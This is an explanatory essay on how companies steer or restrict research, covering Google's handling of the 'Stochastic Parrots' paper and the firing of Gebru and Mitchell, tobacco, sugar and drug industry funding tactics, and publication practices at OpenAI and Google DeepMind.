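In late 2020 a dispute broke out at Google over a paper that reviewed published work on the risks of large language models, programs that learn to predict words from huge amounts of text. Unlike Meta's surveys, the paper was available for anyone to read a few months later. Within three months of the dispute becoming public, both leaders of Google's Ethical AI team had lost their jobs.

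### What the paper argued

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) with a graduate student and five Google employees. Two of the five, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, led the Ethical AI team, which studied the social effects of AI. The paper drew on earlier studies, not new experiments, to argue that researchers should weigh the costs before building ever larger models.

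One concern was energy use. An earlier study had estimated that training one language model, while software automatically tested many designs for it, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. A single training run of BERT, a Google model, took about as much energy as a flight across the United States.

The paper also argued that nobody can properly inspect so much training text. The AI company OpenAI trained its GPT-2 model on web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 percent of American Reddit users were men, and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. The makers of another dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, mostly about sex, a rule that would also remove pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues recommended that builders collect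 only as much text as they could document.

Bender and colleagues also thought language models were diverting research effort. About a quarter of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences cited BERT. Models like BERT scored well on tests of language understanding, partly by exploiting accidental clues in the questions, so they doubted that pursuing higher scores would lead to real understanding. This argument is the most disputable part of the paper, because a model that exploits clues on one test may still have learned something the test doesn't measure.

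Their last argument was that people read meaning into fluent text even when nobody meant anything by it. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because they thought it strung words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Fluency can also hide mistakes in machine translation. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

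These arguments concerned Google's main product. The company had announced in October 2019 that BERT was helping its search engine understand long queries. Schwab (2021) reported in *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics* that such models were used in almost every English search by early 2021. The draft named BERT more than a dozen times, though it also discussed OpenAI's GPT-3.

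### From submission to publication

Simonite's *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (2021) gives the fullest account of the dispute. He seems to have relied mainly on Gebru's and Mitchell's versions of events, according to *Stochastic parrots*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log.

Gebru and Bender agreed to write the paper in September 2020. In October Gebru told Jeff Dean, head of Google's research division, about it, and he replied that he would learn from reading it. The paper passed an internal review, and the authors submitted it that month to a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, as Sánchez García and Gasser recount in *Stochastic Parrots*.

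About a week before Thanksgiving, Megan Kacholia, a Google vice president, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by November 27. Gebru recalls her saying that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable. On Thanksgiving Day Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of objections that Kacholia had told him not to send her. The reviewers proposed no specific changes. According to Gebru's memory and her notes from the time, they thought the paper too bleak and claimed that Google had designed all its uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described.

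Gebru replied with six pages and asked Kacholia how she could revise the paper. The following Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that the authors would withdraw it or remove the names. On Tuesday, December 1, Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she offered to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she would leave after taking time to prepare her team. She sent the second to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory, and their allies. In it, she accused Google of silencing marginalized people and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody acted on them. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the second email.

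Kacholia replied on Wednesday that Google could not agree to the conditions. She wrote that Gebru's employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed, because parts of her email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

More than 1,500 Google employees and about 2,000 outsiders signed a petition calling the episode "unprecedented research censorship", Gizmodo reported. Some outside scientists refused to review Google's papers for conferences (VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020)). Members of Gebru's team asked the company to apologize, reinstate her, and remove Kacholia from their chain of command, as Eidelson and Bergen (2020) reported in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*.

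Mitchell wrote a script to retrieve notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. Google suspended her on January 20, 2021, and fired her on February 19, saying she had taken confidential documents out of the company. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. Google's stated reason for firing her was separate from the paper, although she was collecting the notes because of what had happened to Gebru.

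The authors presented the paper on March 10, 2021, according to UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021). It listed four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to the acknowledgments, the paper had seven authors, and an employer had required some of them to remove their names. In her lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credits the other three: Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

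### Did Google's reasons hold up?

Dean gave the company's account in an email to staff on December 3. He wrote that Google requires two weeks to review a paper, but that the authors had shared this one only a day before the conference deadline and submitted it without waiting for comments. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the project before she started writing, and had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. Both accounts could be true, since many colleagues may have known about the paper even if it missed the two-week rule. Dean also wrote that the paper had been approved for submission. By late November, the reviewers had had it for more than two weeks, so lateness was no longer a reason to withdraw it.

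Dean's other complaint was that the paper ignored too much relevant research, including newer work on making models more efficient and less biased. The complaint has some merit. The 284-tonne figure comes from an unusually wasteful procedure and is more than 400 times the estimate for training a version of BERT once. But MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* reports that the draft had 128 references and mentioned several efforts to cut the size and cost of models and to measure their bias. The draft argued that these efforts were not enough. The published version discusses smaller models and energy-saving tools, but says much less about removing bias from a model after training.

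Authors normally fix gaps like these by revising. Gebru had asked how to do so, and Bender said she was open to adding references. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Other Google researchers told Simonite that authors could usually work through managers' objections to an AI paper, though Dean said reviewers sometimes reject papers outright. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, although Dean had said it did not meet Google's standard for publication.

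Gebru says that Google fired her, while Dean wrote that the company accepted "her decision to resign". She had said that she would leave if Google refused her conditions, but on a later date to be agreed. Google instead ended her job at once and cited her conduct. Firing therefore seems the better description of what happened on December 2, even if she was the first to mention leaving.

Gebru had also spent two years criticizing how Google treated women and Black employees, and one colleague called her behavior "very far outside the norm". Google told Simonite that managers had held back details of the feedback because they feared Gebru would spread it around the company. This may explain the secrecy and the abrupt dismissal, but not product leaders' objections to the paper, which came before she sent either email.

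### The "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru left, Reuters reported that Google had begun a new kind of publication review, the internal check a paper must pass before release (carried in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'*, 2020). Employees said the policy began in June 2020. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects, including bias in Google's own services, face analysis, categories of race, gender or political affiliation, the oil industry, China, Iran, Israel, COVID-19, religion, self-driving vehicles, and systems that recommend content. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper went through this review.

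The reporters found three papers whose authors had softened them at the company's request.

- The first was about recommendation software of the kind YouTube uses. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that they need not hide the real challenges. The draft had warned of disinformation, discrimination and political polarization, and it mentioned YouTube. In the published paper the authors wrote instead that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. They had removed every reference to Google products.
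- In a paper on understanding foreign languages, the authors toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. The published version still lets readers infer that there were some, because the authors describe reviewing and fixing inaccurate translations.
- The third group of researchers had found that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, they published the finding but removed a passage on how such leaks might break copyright or European privacy law.

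The third change is the easiest to defend, since computer scientists are not experts on European privacy law. But Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained internally that lawyers had altered a paper on language models, probably this one. He said they had played down the problems it reported and removed references to Google's technology, and compared this to "Big Brother stepping in". The change to the recommendation paper is worse, because Google's request led the authors to replace a warning with something close to its opposite.

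Dean said that Google researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Three altered papers would be a small share of those, but reporters could find only the cases employees were willing to describe. Google declined to comment on the report.

### What Google changed

In February 2021 Google put its responsible-AI teams, including Gebru and Mitchell's, under a single executive, Marian Croak. Dean apologized for not handling Gebru's departure "with more sensitivity" and promised researchers firmer guidance on the company's priorities. A Google source told Simonite this meant more input from lawyers and product teams on sensitive or commercial subjects.

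Research managers told staff that month they were testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks, and that most papers would need no extra vetting, according to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. In its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), Google said it had made the review process more consistent and transparent, and had appointed specialists to look at certain sensitive employee departures.

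Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker, former members of the Ethical AI team, said in June 2022 that they had seen little progress on Google's other promises for the department. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team Google is light* (2022) also quotes Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, who thought the company was "heading in the right direction". Neither view establishes whether the review process had improved. A clearer process can also be stricter, and Google's AI laboratory, now Google DeepMind, tightened its publication rules again in later years.

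### The four tests

The Google case passes the first test because Google's managers knew what the paper said. It passes the second because Dean acknowledged in writing, within days, the decision he and Kacholia had made. Few companies in the earlier cases confirmed such a decision that quickly.

The third test, whether a threat to the business was a reason for Google's objection, is less certain. No published memo says that the paper would hurt sales. By Gebru's account, product leaders objected and the reviewers defended Google's own uses of the technology, which suggests a business motive. A Google employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf battle between the Ethical AI team and groups closer to the product teams. But the paper was mild enough that publishing it would probably have done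 Google very little harm. Language Log's writer found it so uncontroversial that he could not see why approving it would have been a problem. Mitchell had told executives that publishing it would help show that Google could police itself.

Microsoft had handled a similar situation differently. In 2018, when Gebru worked there, she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT published evidence that face-analysis services from Microsoft and IBM worked almost perfectly on white men and badly on Black women. A product manager questioned her about it, and then her laboratory promoted a newspaper story about the study on its homepage. Microsoft kept its researchers relatively isolated from the business, whereas Google's product leaders had a say over the 2020 paper.

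The paper clearly fails the fourth test. Its evidence was already public, and two of its authors did not work for Google. The company had also offered to let it appear without the names of Google employees, so managers may have cared more about who was making the criticism than about whether anyone read it. The dispute then made the paper famous. Bender's list of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, runs from 2020 to 2024 and includes a 2022 headline about a Google paper that cites the disputed one.

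Google therefore did not suppress the finding, but it took three authors' names off the paper and lost the team's leaders, as well as Bengio, who resigned and joined Apple. Gebru continued her research elsewhere. DAIR, the institute she founded, held an event on what had happened since the paper appeared (*Stochastic Parrots Day*, 2023).

Outsiders would find it harder to replace the team's work inside Google. Team members had helped stop Gmail's suggested replies from assuming that an engineer was a man, and had helped persuade Google to sell only a limited face-recognition service while competitors sold theirs for police use. Google said hundreds of other employees still worked on responsible AI, so some of this work presumably continued.

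The effect on later papers is even harder to measure. Some of the remaining researchers feared that the company would police their work more closely. If any of them chose safer subjects as a result, there would be no rejected drafts for reporters to find.

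## How can a company bias its research without burying any result?

Agenda selection, the choice of which questions get staff, money and data, can mislead people even if a company publishes every result and every result is true.

Even if the paint company's chemist had never discovered that its pigment gives children rashes, the company could still have biased its research. It could put its chemists to work on other causes of rashes, such as soap and damp. It could share its sales records with university researchers but not its customers' complaints. When it did test the pigment, it could compare it with an older, harsher one. It could also hire and promote chemists whose methods rarely find a problem. Each study might be honest and even useful, but a doctor who read them all would think paint has little to do with rashes. Nobody at the company would have to plan this, because a manager who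 pays for whatever seems useful to the business could make all four choices.

### Tobacco money and other causes of disease

In December 1953, after newspapers reported that cigarette tar gave mice cancer, the heads of the big American tobacco companies agreed to use scientific research to counter the evidence. The following year they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, with a prominent geneticist in charge. Its stated purpose was to support research on smoking and health, but it mainly found, paid for and promoted research that contradicted the evidence against smoking, according to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018).

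Some of that research was good. The committee supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, a subject asbestos companies had kept out of the Saranac Laboratory's published report. Tobacco companies liked his work because every other cause of lung cancer made it easier to dispute the role of cigarettes.

Philip Morris used the same approach in the 1990s to defend smoking in the home. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing* describes talking points that cited studies linking children's breathing problems to damp, infections, heredity and cooking with gas. A study of damp and asthma can be entirely correct, and it misleads only when it is cited in a collection that includes nothing about smoke.

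Companies also tried to influence what governments studied. In 1943 the sugar industry set up a foundation to pay for research that supported its position, and in 1954 the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. The National Cancer Institute later invited tobacco companies to help plan its search for a less dangerous cigarette, because it thought they had expertise it lacked. Looking for a safer cigarette was reasonable, but cigarette makers had an obvious interest in studying that rather than how to get people to stop smoking.

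The tobacco companies' purpose is clear because lawsuits and whistleblowers exposed their internal documents. Without them, the grant to Hueper would look like ordinary generosity. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that a 1998 legal settlement forced the committee's successor and two other industry research bodies to close.

### Passing on only the convenient studies

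Historians can't easily say how much these tactics delayed action on smoking, because many doctors and legislators smoked and the companies also gave money to politicians. Weatherall and colleagues built a computer model that leaves out such influences. In one version, scientists test which of two options is better, and policy makers read some of their results. A propagandist, who neither invents results nor pays for research, reads all the scientists' results but passes on to the policy makers only those that favour the worse option.

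This small example uses numbers from one of their simulations. An old treatment helps 50 percent of patients and a new one helps 55 percent. Twenty scientists each try the new treatment on ten patients, so on average it helps 110 of the 200. Because each sample is small, about a quarter of the scientists will see fewer than five patients improve, just by chance. The company that sells the old treatment sends those five studies, in which the new one helped about 17 of 50 patients, to a health minister. She has also heard directly from four other scientists, whose patients did as well as expected, with 22 of 40 improving. In the combined results, the new treatment helped 39 of 90 patients, or 43 percent, so she sticks with the old one.

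If she had heard from all twenty scientists as well as the company, her total would have been 127 of 250, just over half. She would have chosen correctly, despite counting the five unlucky studies twice. Weatherall and colleagues also ran the model without double counting and found that the propagandist was weaker but still effective.

Larger studies are a better defence than more studies. If each scientist treated 100 patients, about 13 percent of the scientists would get a misleading result. With 1,000 patients each, fewer than one in a thousand would. But if twenty more scientists each treated ten patients, the company would have about ten misleading studies to send instead of five, and the minister would probably still have time for only four scientists.

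In another version, the propagandist runs its own trials, publishes only the convenient ones and withholds the rest, as happened with the antidepressants. Weatherall and colleagues concluded that passing on other people's work is often the better tactic, especially when many scientists are running small studies. It costs less, and readers can't dismiss the studies as the company's own.

The policy makers in the model start out doubting the better option and never ask why the company chose those five studies, though a real minister might. Weatherall and colleagues claim only that the tactic could have worked even if politics and habit had played no part, not that the model proves what happened with tobacco.

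### Paying scientists who already agree

A company can also influence which studies get done. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) give the example of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats precede most heart attacks, so many cardiologists thought suppressing them would save lives. Researchers around the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown were cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients died, which took years to establish. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

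Drug companies funded research that used a quicker method of testing heart-rhythm drugs, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the FDA should evaluate them. Winkle lost his contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death, and they are estimated to have killed tens of thousands of people or more. Holman and Bruner stress that Morganroth held the same views before he took the companies' money, and that several company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

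One model has 20 researchers whose methods differ in how favourably they measure a drug. A company pays for extra trials by those whose methods favour its drug. Researchers sometimes leave, and each newcomer learns a method from someone already in the field, most likely someone who runs a lot of trials.

In an invented example, half of untreated patients do well, but only 45 percent of those who take a drug do. Five researchers each treat 75 patients with it. Four use a strict method and correctly record 45 percent successes, while the fifth uses a lenient method and records 55 percent. The pooled figure is 47 percent, so the drug looks worse than no treatment. The company then pays the fifth researcher to treat another 100 patients. When one of the strict researchers retires, the fifth has a 44 percent chance of training the replacement, up from 25 percent. Suppose she does, and the company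 also pays the newcomer to treat 100 extra patients. The pooled figure is now 51 percent, so the drug looks better than no treatment. Nobody has changed her mind or misreported a result. Without the company's money, the figure would have been 49 percent even with the same newcomer.

Public funding can make this bias worse. In the simulations, a government agency that funded the most productive researchers favoured those whom companies had already made productive. The agency reduced the bias only if it ignored company-funded trials when choosing whom to fund.

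Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that no company knows in advance how often each scientist's method will favour its product. In their version of the model, the company has to learn this from results as they come in, and the company could still pull the scientists away from the truth. They also doubt that a government agency could reliably tell which scientists had company money, since disclosures are often poor. Handing out public grants at random worked in their model, and the agency doesn't need to know who has company money to do it.

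Both versions depend on scientists disagreeing about method. If everyone measured deaths, the company would have nobody to favour.

### Who pays, and what they find

In a 2018 review, Alice Fabbri and colleagues at the University of Sydney gathered 36 studies of how companies influence research topics. In 19 of them, researchers compared topics by sponsor and found that companies favour research on products and processes they can sell. Another seven drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, and in the other ten, researchers asked scientists about their experience. *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (University of Sydney, 2018) explains that food companies tend to pay for work on single nutrients instead of whole diets because they can add a nutrient to a product and advertise it.

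Fabbri and colleagues also looked at projects sponsored by food companies. About 40 percent concerned lack of exercise and 10 percent concerned highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Lack of exercise does contribute to obesity, but a company that sells sugary drinks would much rather talk about that than about its drinks. The figures may not be typical, because only Coca-Cola and a research centre run by the chocolate maker Mars had published enough detail to analyse.

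Other evidence is less clear. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017) looked at studies that follow large groups of people over time and found no significant difference in topics between those funded by companies and the rest. Few of the studies disclosed food-industry money, however, so the paper could have missed a real difference. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that researchers also disagree about whether ties to companies have skewed what universities study. It adds that the usual method, asking scientists, has a weakness because they may not notice what has influenced them.

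Lundh and colleagues' Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

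Lundh and colleagues found that the sponsored studies were about as sound as the others on standard checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment, so bad technique doesn't explain the gap. The choice of comparison probably explains part of it. Suppose a new drug helps 40 patients in 100, a placebo helps 30, and a cheap older drug helps 45. A perfectly run trial against the placebo will show that the new drug works, and doctors may never learn that the old one works better. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a 2006 overview found that most company-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug.

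Withheld trials may also explain some of the gap. Wording may too, since the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often. A company might also get favourable results because it pays for large trials only of drugs that already look promising, which would be good judgement rather than bias.

### What AI companies publish about safety

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues applied the same kind of topic count to AI. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to pick out the 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with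 two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

Companies' safety work mostly covered alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) and testing models, largely before release. Universities did most of the work on bias, such as a model making more mistakes about one group of people than another.

The researchers then searched the titles and abstracts of all the generative AI papers for words related to eight areas where AI already in use may do harm. The last two columns below show their counts divided by each group's total output, which was 3,578 papers for the universities and 1,527 for the companies.

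| Area | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

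These areas make up only 4 percent of the companies' papers, but just 6 percent of the universities', though Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" them. The companies published far less often than the universities on medicine, misinformation and finance, twice as often on accuracy, and about as often on the rest. Safety overall also made up a larger share of the companies' papers, 16 percent against 12. Nobody in either group had published on whether people become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them, although families were already suing the chatbot company Character.AI over teenagers' self-harm.

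The counts are rough. A paper on diagnosing patients would not count as medical unless its title or abstract also used one of the researchers' search terms, such as "hospital" or "clinician". The researchers left out system cards, the reports developers publish with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Some of these discuss the risk that a model will persuade people. The data stop in March 2025, so they cannot show whether companies have responded to the lawsuits since. Strauss and colleagues belong to a project that campaigns for more disclosure by AI companies, but they published enough of their figures for readers to reach a milder conclusion than theirs.

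### Is this bias or division of labour?

One reply is that companies should study what they are best placed to study. They have computers, staff and full access to their own models, so it makes sense for them to work on training and testing, while university researchers with colleagues in hospitals look at medicine. Lisa Bero, who worked on both the Sydney and the Cochrane reviews, said it was "self-evident" that industries will fund research on their own products, but added that this doesn't always serve public health.

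This reply is convincing for alignment but much less so for misinformation. Only the companies can see the records of what people ask their chatbots, what the chatbots answer, and which failures users report. If each group studied what only it could see, the companies would lead research on how their products mislead people in practice. Instead, the universities published on misinformation at nearly three times the companies' rate, without access to those records.

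Companies may be doing this research without publishing it. They monitor their products and change them in response to users' complaints, so somebody must be looking at the records. In that case, the companies have chosen what to publish rather than what to study, and readers can't tell which from a list of published topics.

Topic counts are also little help in judging motive. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial pressure and a belief, common among people who work on AI, that future systems could cause a catastrophe. Someone who sincerely holds that belief would choose to work on alignment at a university too. Alignment research also has commercial value because it makes chatbots better at doing what customers ask, so a researcher's conviction and her employer's interest would often lead to the same project. Morganroth was also sincere, which affects how much blame he deserves but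 not what happened to the patients who took the drugs.

People often move between universities and AI companies, and tracking researchers through these moves would be a better way to measure the companies' influence. If researchers switched topics soon after joining a company, that would suggest the company was steering them. If they had worked on alignment for years beforehand, the company may have picked them for it, as in Holman and Bruner's model. Strauss and colleagues mention these moves but compare only institutions, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

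## What evidence is there that frontier AI companies steer their research?

Evidence from inside frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general models, is needed to show whether managers push researchers towards convenient subjects, because counts of published papers can't. There is much less of this evidence than there is for Exxon or 3M. The best evidence would be a contract or memo that outsiders can read. Testimony from a named person about her own work is also good. Unnamed employees who talk to reporters are harder to rely on, because nobody else can question them. A run of resignations is weaker evidence still, because people leave jobs for many reasons.

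### Contracts that forbid criticism

From at least 2019, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The practice became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, refused to sign and described the terms to a reporter at the news site Vox. OpenAI dropped the terms that year.

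A similar clause at Google DeepMind became public in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. On the same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also left over military work, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he signed in 2024. Other British staff then checked their contracts, and some found the same wording. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, *The Washington Post* reviewed one of these contracts.

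On October 30 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later a spokesperson said that new contracts no longer forbid criticism after employment ends. Existing contracts did not change. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* quotes Google as saying it has "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

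The clause would probably be unenforceable under British law in the most serious cases. An employer can't use a contract to stop a worker from disclosing information that she reasonably believes to be in the public interest and that tends to show a crime or a danger to health and safety, for example. A finding that a model is dangerous might well qualify, but a general complaint that the company neglects safety research might not. One employee thought that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people".

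The OpenAI and Google contracts restrict what people say about their employer, and a company might want that only to avoid bad publicity. Neither Liguori nor Kirsch is reported to have said that Google blocked any research. But the contracts make it harder to infer anything from silence, so for years the lack of complaints from former OpenAI staff was poor evidence that they had nothing to complain about.

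### Brundage's reasons for leaving

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years. He ran its policy research, and in his last job he advised the company's executives and board on how ready they were for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do. He resigned in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave several reasons, including that OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its output, that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me".

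He thought it reasonable for companies to limit what their researchers publish, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules. But he said that for him "the constraints have become too much". He also lacked time for some of the research he cared about. He wanted to be less biased, too, because it is hard to be impartial about an organisation when you work with its people every day.

Brundage is a good witness. He knew the rules from both sides, and he wasn't writing out of resentment, since the same post encourages people to work at OpenAI. But he doesn't mention any paper that the company blocked, or say that reviewers objected to unwelcome results. His complaint is at least as consistent with a cautious company that checks everything as with one that hides bad news. It also mostly concerns policy research, which he thought people could often do better from outside. He was less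 sure this was true of technical safety work.

The post is some evidence against tight control. Brundage wrote it while he still worked at OpenAI, and it said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. He added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. A colleague who had worked closely with him left soon afterwards and thanked the company in a farewell message for supporting neglected work. The colleague had worked on tests for dangerous abilities and whether AI systems could have feelings, among other things.

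OpenAI broke up Brundage's team when he left. The team's economic researchers had already been moving under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's first chief economist.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the economic damage AI might do, such as job losses. The magazine based this on four unnamed sources and on messages written by two named people.

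Tom Cunningham, an economist on an OpenAI research team, left in September 2025 and moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In a farewell message, he wrote that the team was caught between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At least one other member of the team had also left.

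Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered on the company's internal messaging system. He said OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but because it was the leading company putting AI into the world, and not only a research institution, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told *Wired* that OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team studied where AI might cause disruption as well as where it brought benefits. CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) reports the company's position that it has only expanded the team's scope.

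Friedlander's reply could be true without answering the complaint, because a team can gain staff and cover more subjects and still find it easier to publish good news. But neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes a particular study that OpenAI stopped. Cunningham wrote his message to colleagues who knew the work and could have contradicted him, which makes it stronger evidence than the unnamed sources' accounts, though it is still one man's judgement of where his team was heading.

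In his message, Kwon may have meant that OpenAI should propose a remedy whenever it publishes a problem. If managers made this a condition for publishing, it would delay only bad news, since good news needs no remedy. He may instead have meant that the company has to consider how its research affects its reputation. Executives' views on how to handle awkward research are rarely available in writing, but this message contains no decision about any finding.

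Gizmodo reports that Chatterji, whose team studies AI's effects on jobs, answers to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane is responsible for the company's dealings with governments and became known for handling political crises for President Bill Clinton. Arora and colleagues argued that corporate research survives only if managers insulate it from the business, and this reporting line does little to insulate it.

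One of the team's results at the time was that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Fifty minutes is about a tenth of an eight-hour day, so nine workers could do the work of ten. An employer might use the time to produce more, or might lay off one of the ten. Governments most want to know which of these happens, and they can't learn that from a figure for minutes saved. A team that published many such figures and nothing on layoffs would be practising agenda selection, even if every figure was right.

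Estimates of job losses may not hurt an AI company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate a large share of office work. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to get regulations that suited it. Such warnings are also a sign to investors and customers that the product is powerful. They are more awkward for a company that wants governments to stay friendly, so OpenAI's motive, if it had one, may have been more political than commercial.

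### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to seven current and former scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Managers could hold a paper back for up to six months and refused some altogether, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. The refused papers included ones that gave away sensitive details of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and comparisons that made Gemini look bad.

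An Egyptian account of the story, Sada Elbalad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, says that DeepMind stopped a paper suggesting that Gemini was less capable and less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4, and another on security weaknesses in ChatGPT because it feared OpenAI would see that paper as hostile. Someone close to DeepMind replied that the company does not block security research, but gives the maker of a flawed product time to fix it before publishing.

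DeepMind said that it still shared a great deal of research and acknowledged that its policy had changed. ITdaily traces the change to DeepMind's 2023 merger with Google Brain. It also reports that teams working on Gemini products now get more resources than research teams do, which affects what people study as well as what they publish. One former researcher said that not being allowed to publish was "a career killer".

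Trade secrecy explains most of this. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and other companies built on it while Google was slow to profit from it. DeepMind now faces strong competition from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the scientists told the newspaper that the new rules were meant to protect its lead. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that DeepMind also made some employees wait up to a year before joining a competitor.

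Trade secrecy is a poor explanation for blocking the comparison with GPT-4, because OpenAI would learn nothing about how to build a model from hearing that Gemini did worse on some test. The most natural motive is that the result was bad for Gemini, although the paper may also have been weak, and none of these accounts describes its methods. Trade secrecy can't explain the refusal of the ChatGPT paper either, and a simple wish to win customers can't explain it, since the paper would have embarrassed a competitor. Managers may have worried that OpenAI would respond by publishing flaws in Gemini. If leading companies all held back for that reason, users of every model would know less about the risks, even if no company hid faults in its own product.

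Likewise, an estimate by OpenAI's economists of how many jobs AI will replace wouldn't show a competitor how to train a model, even if some of the data behind it is confidential.

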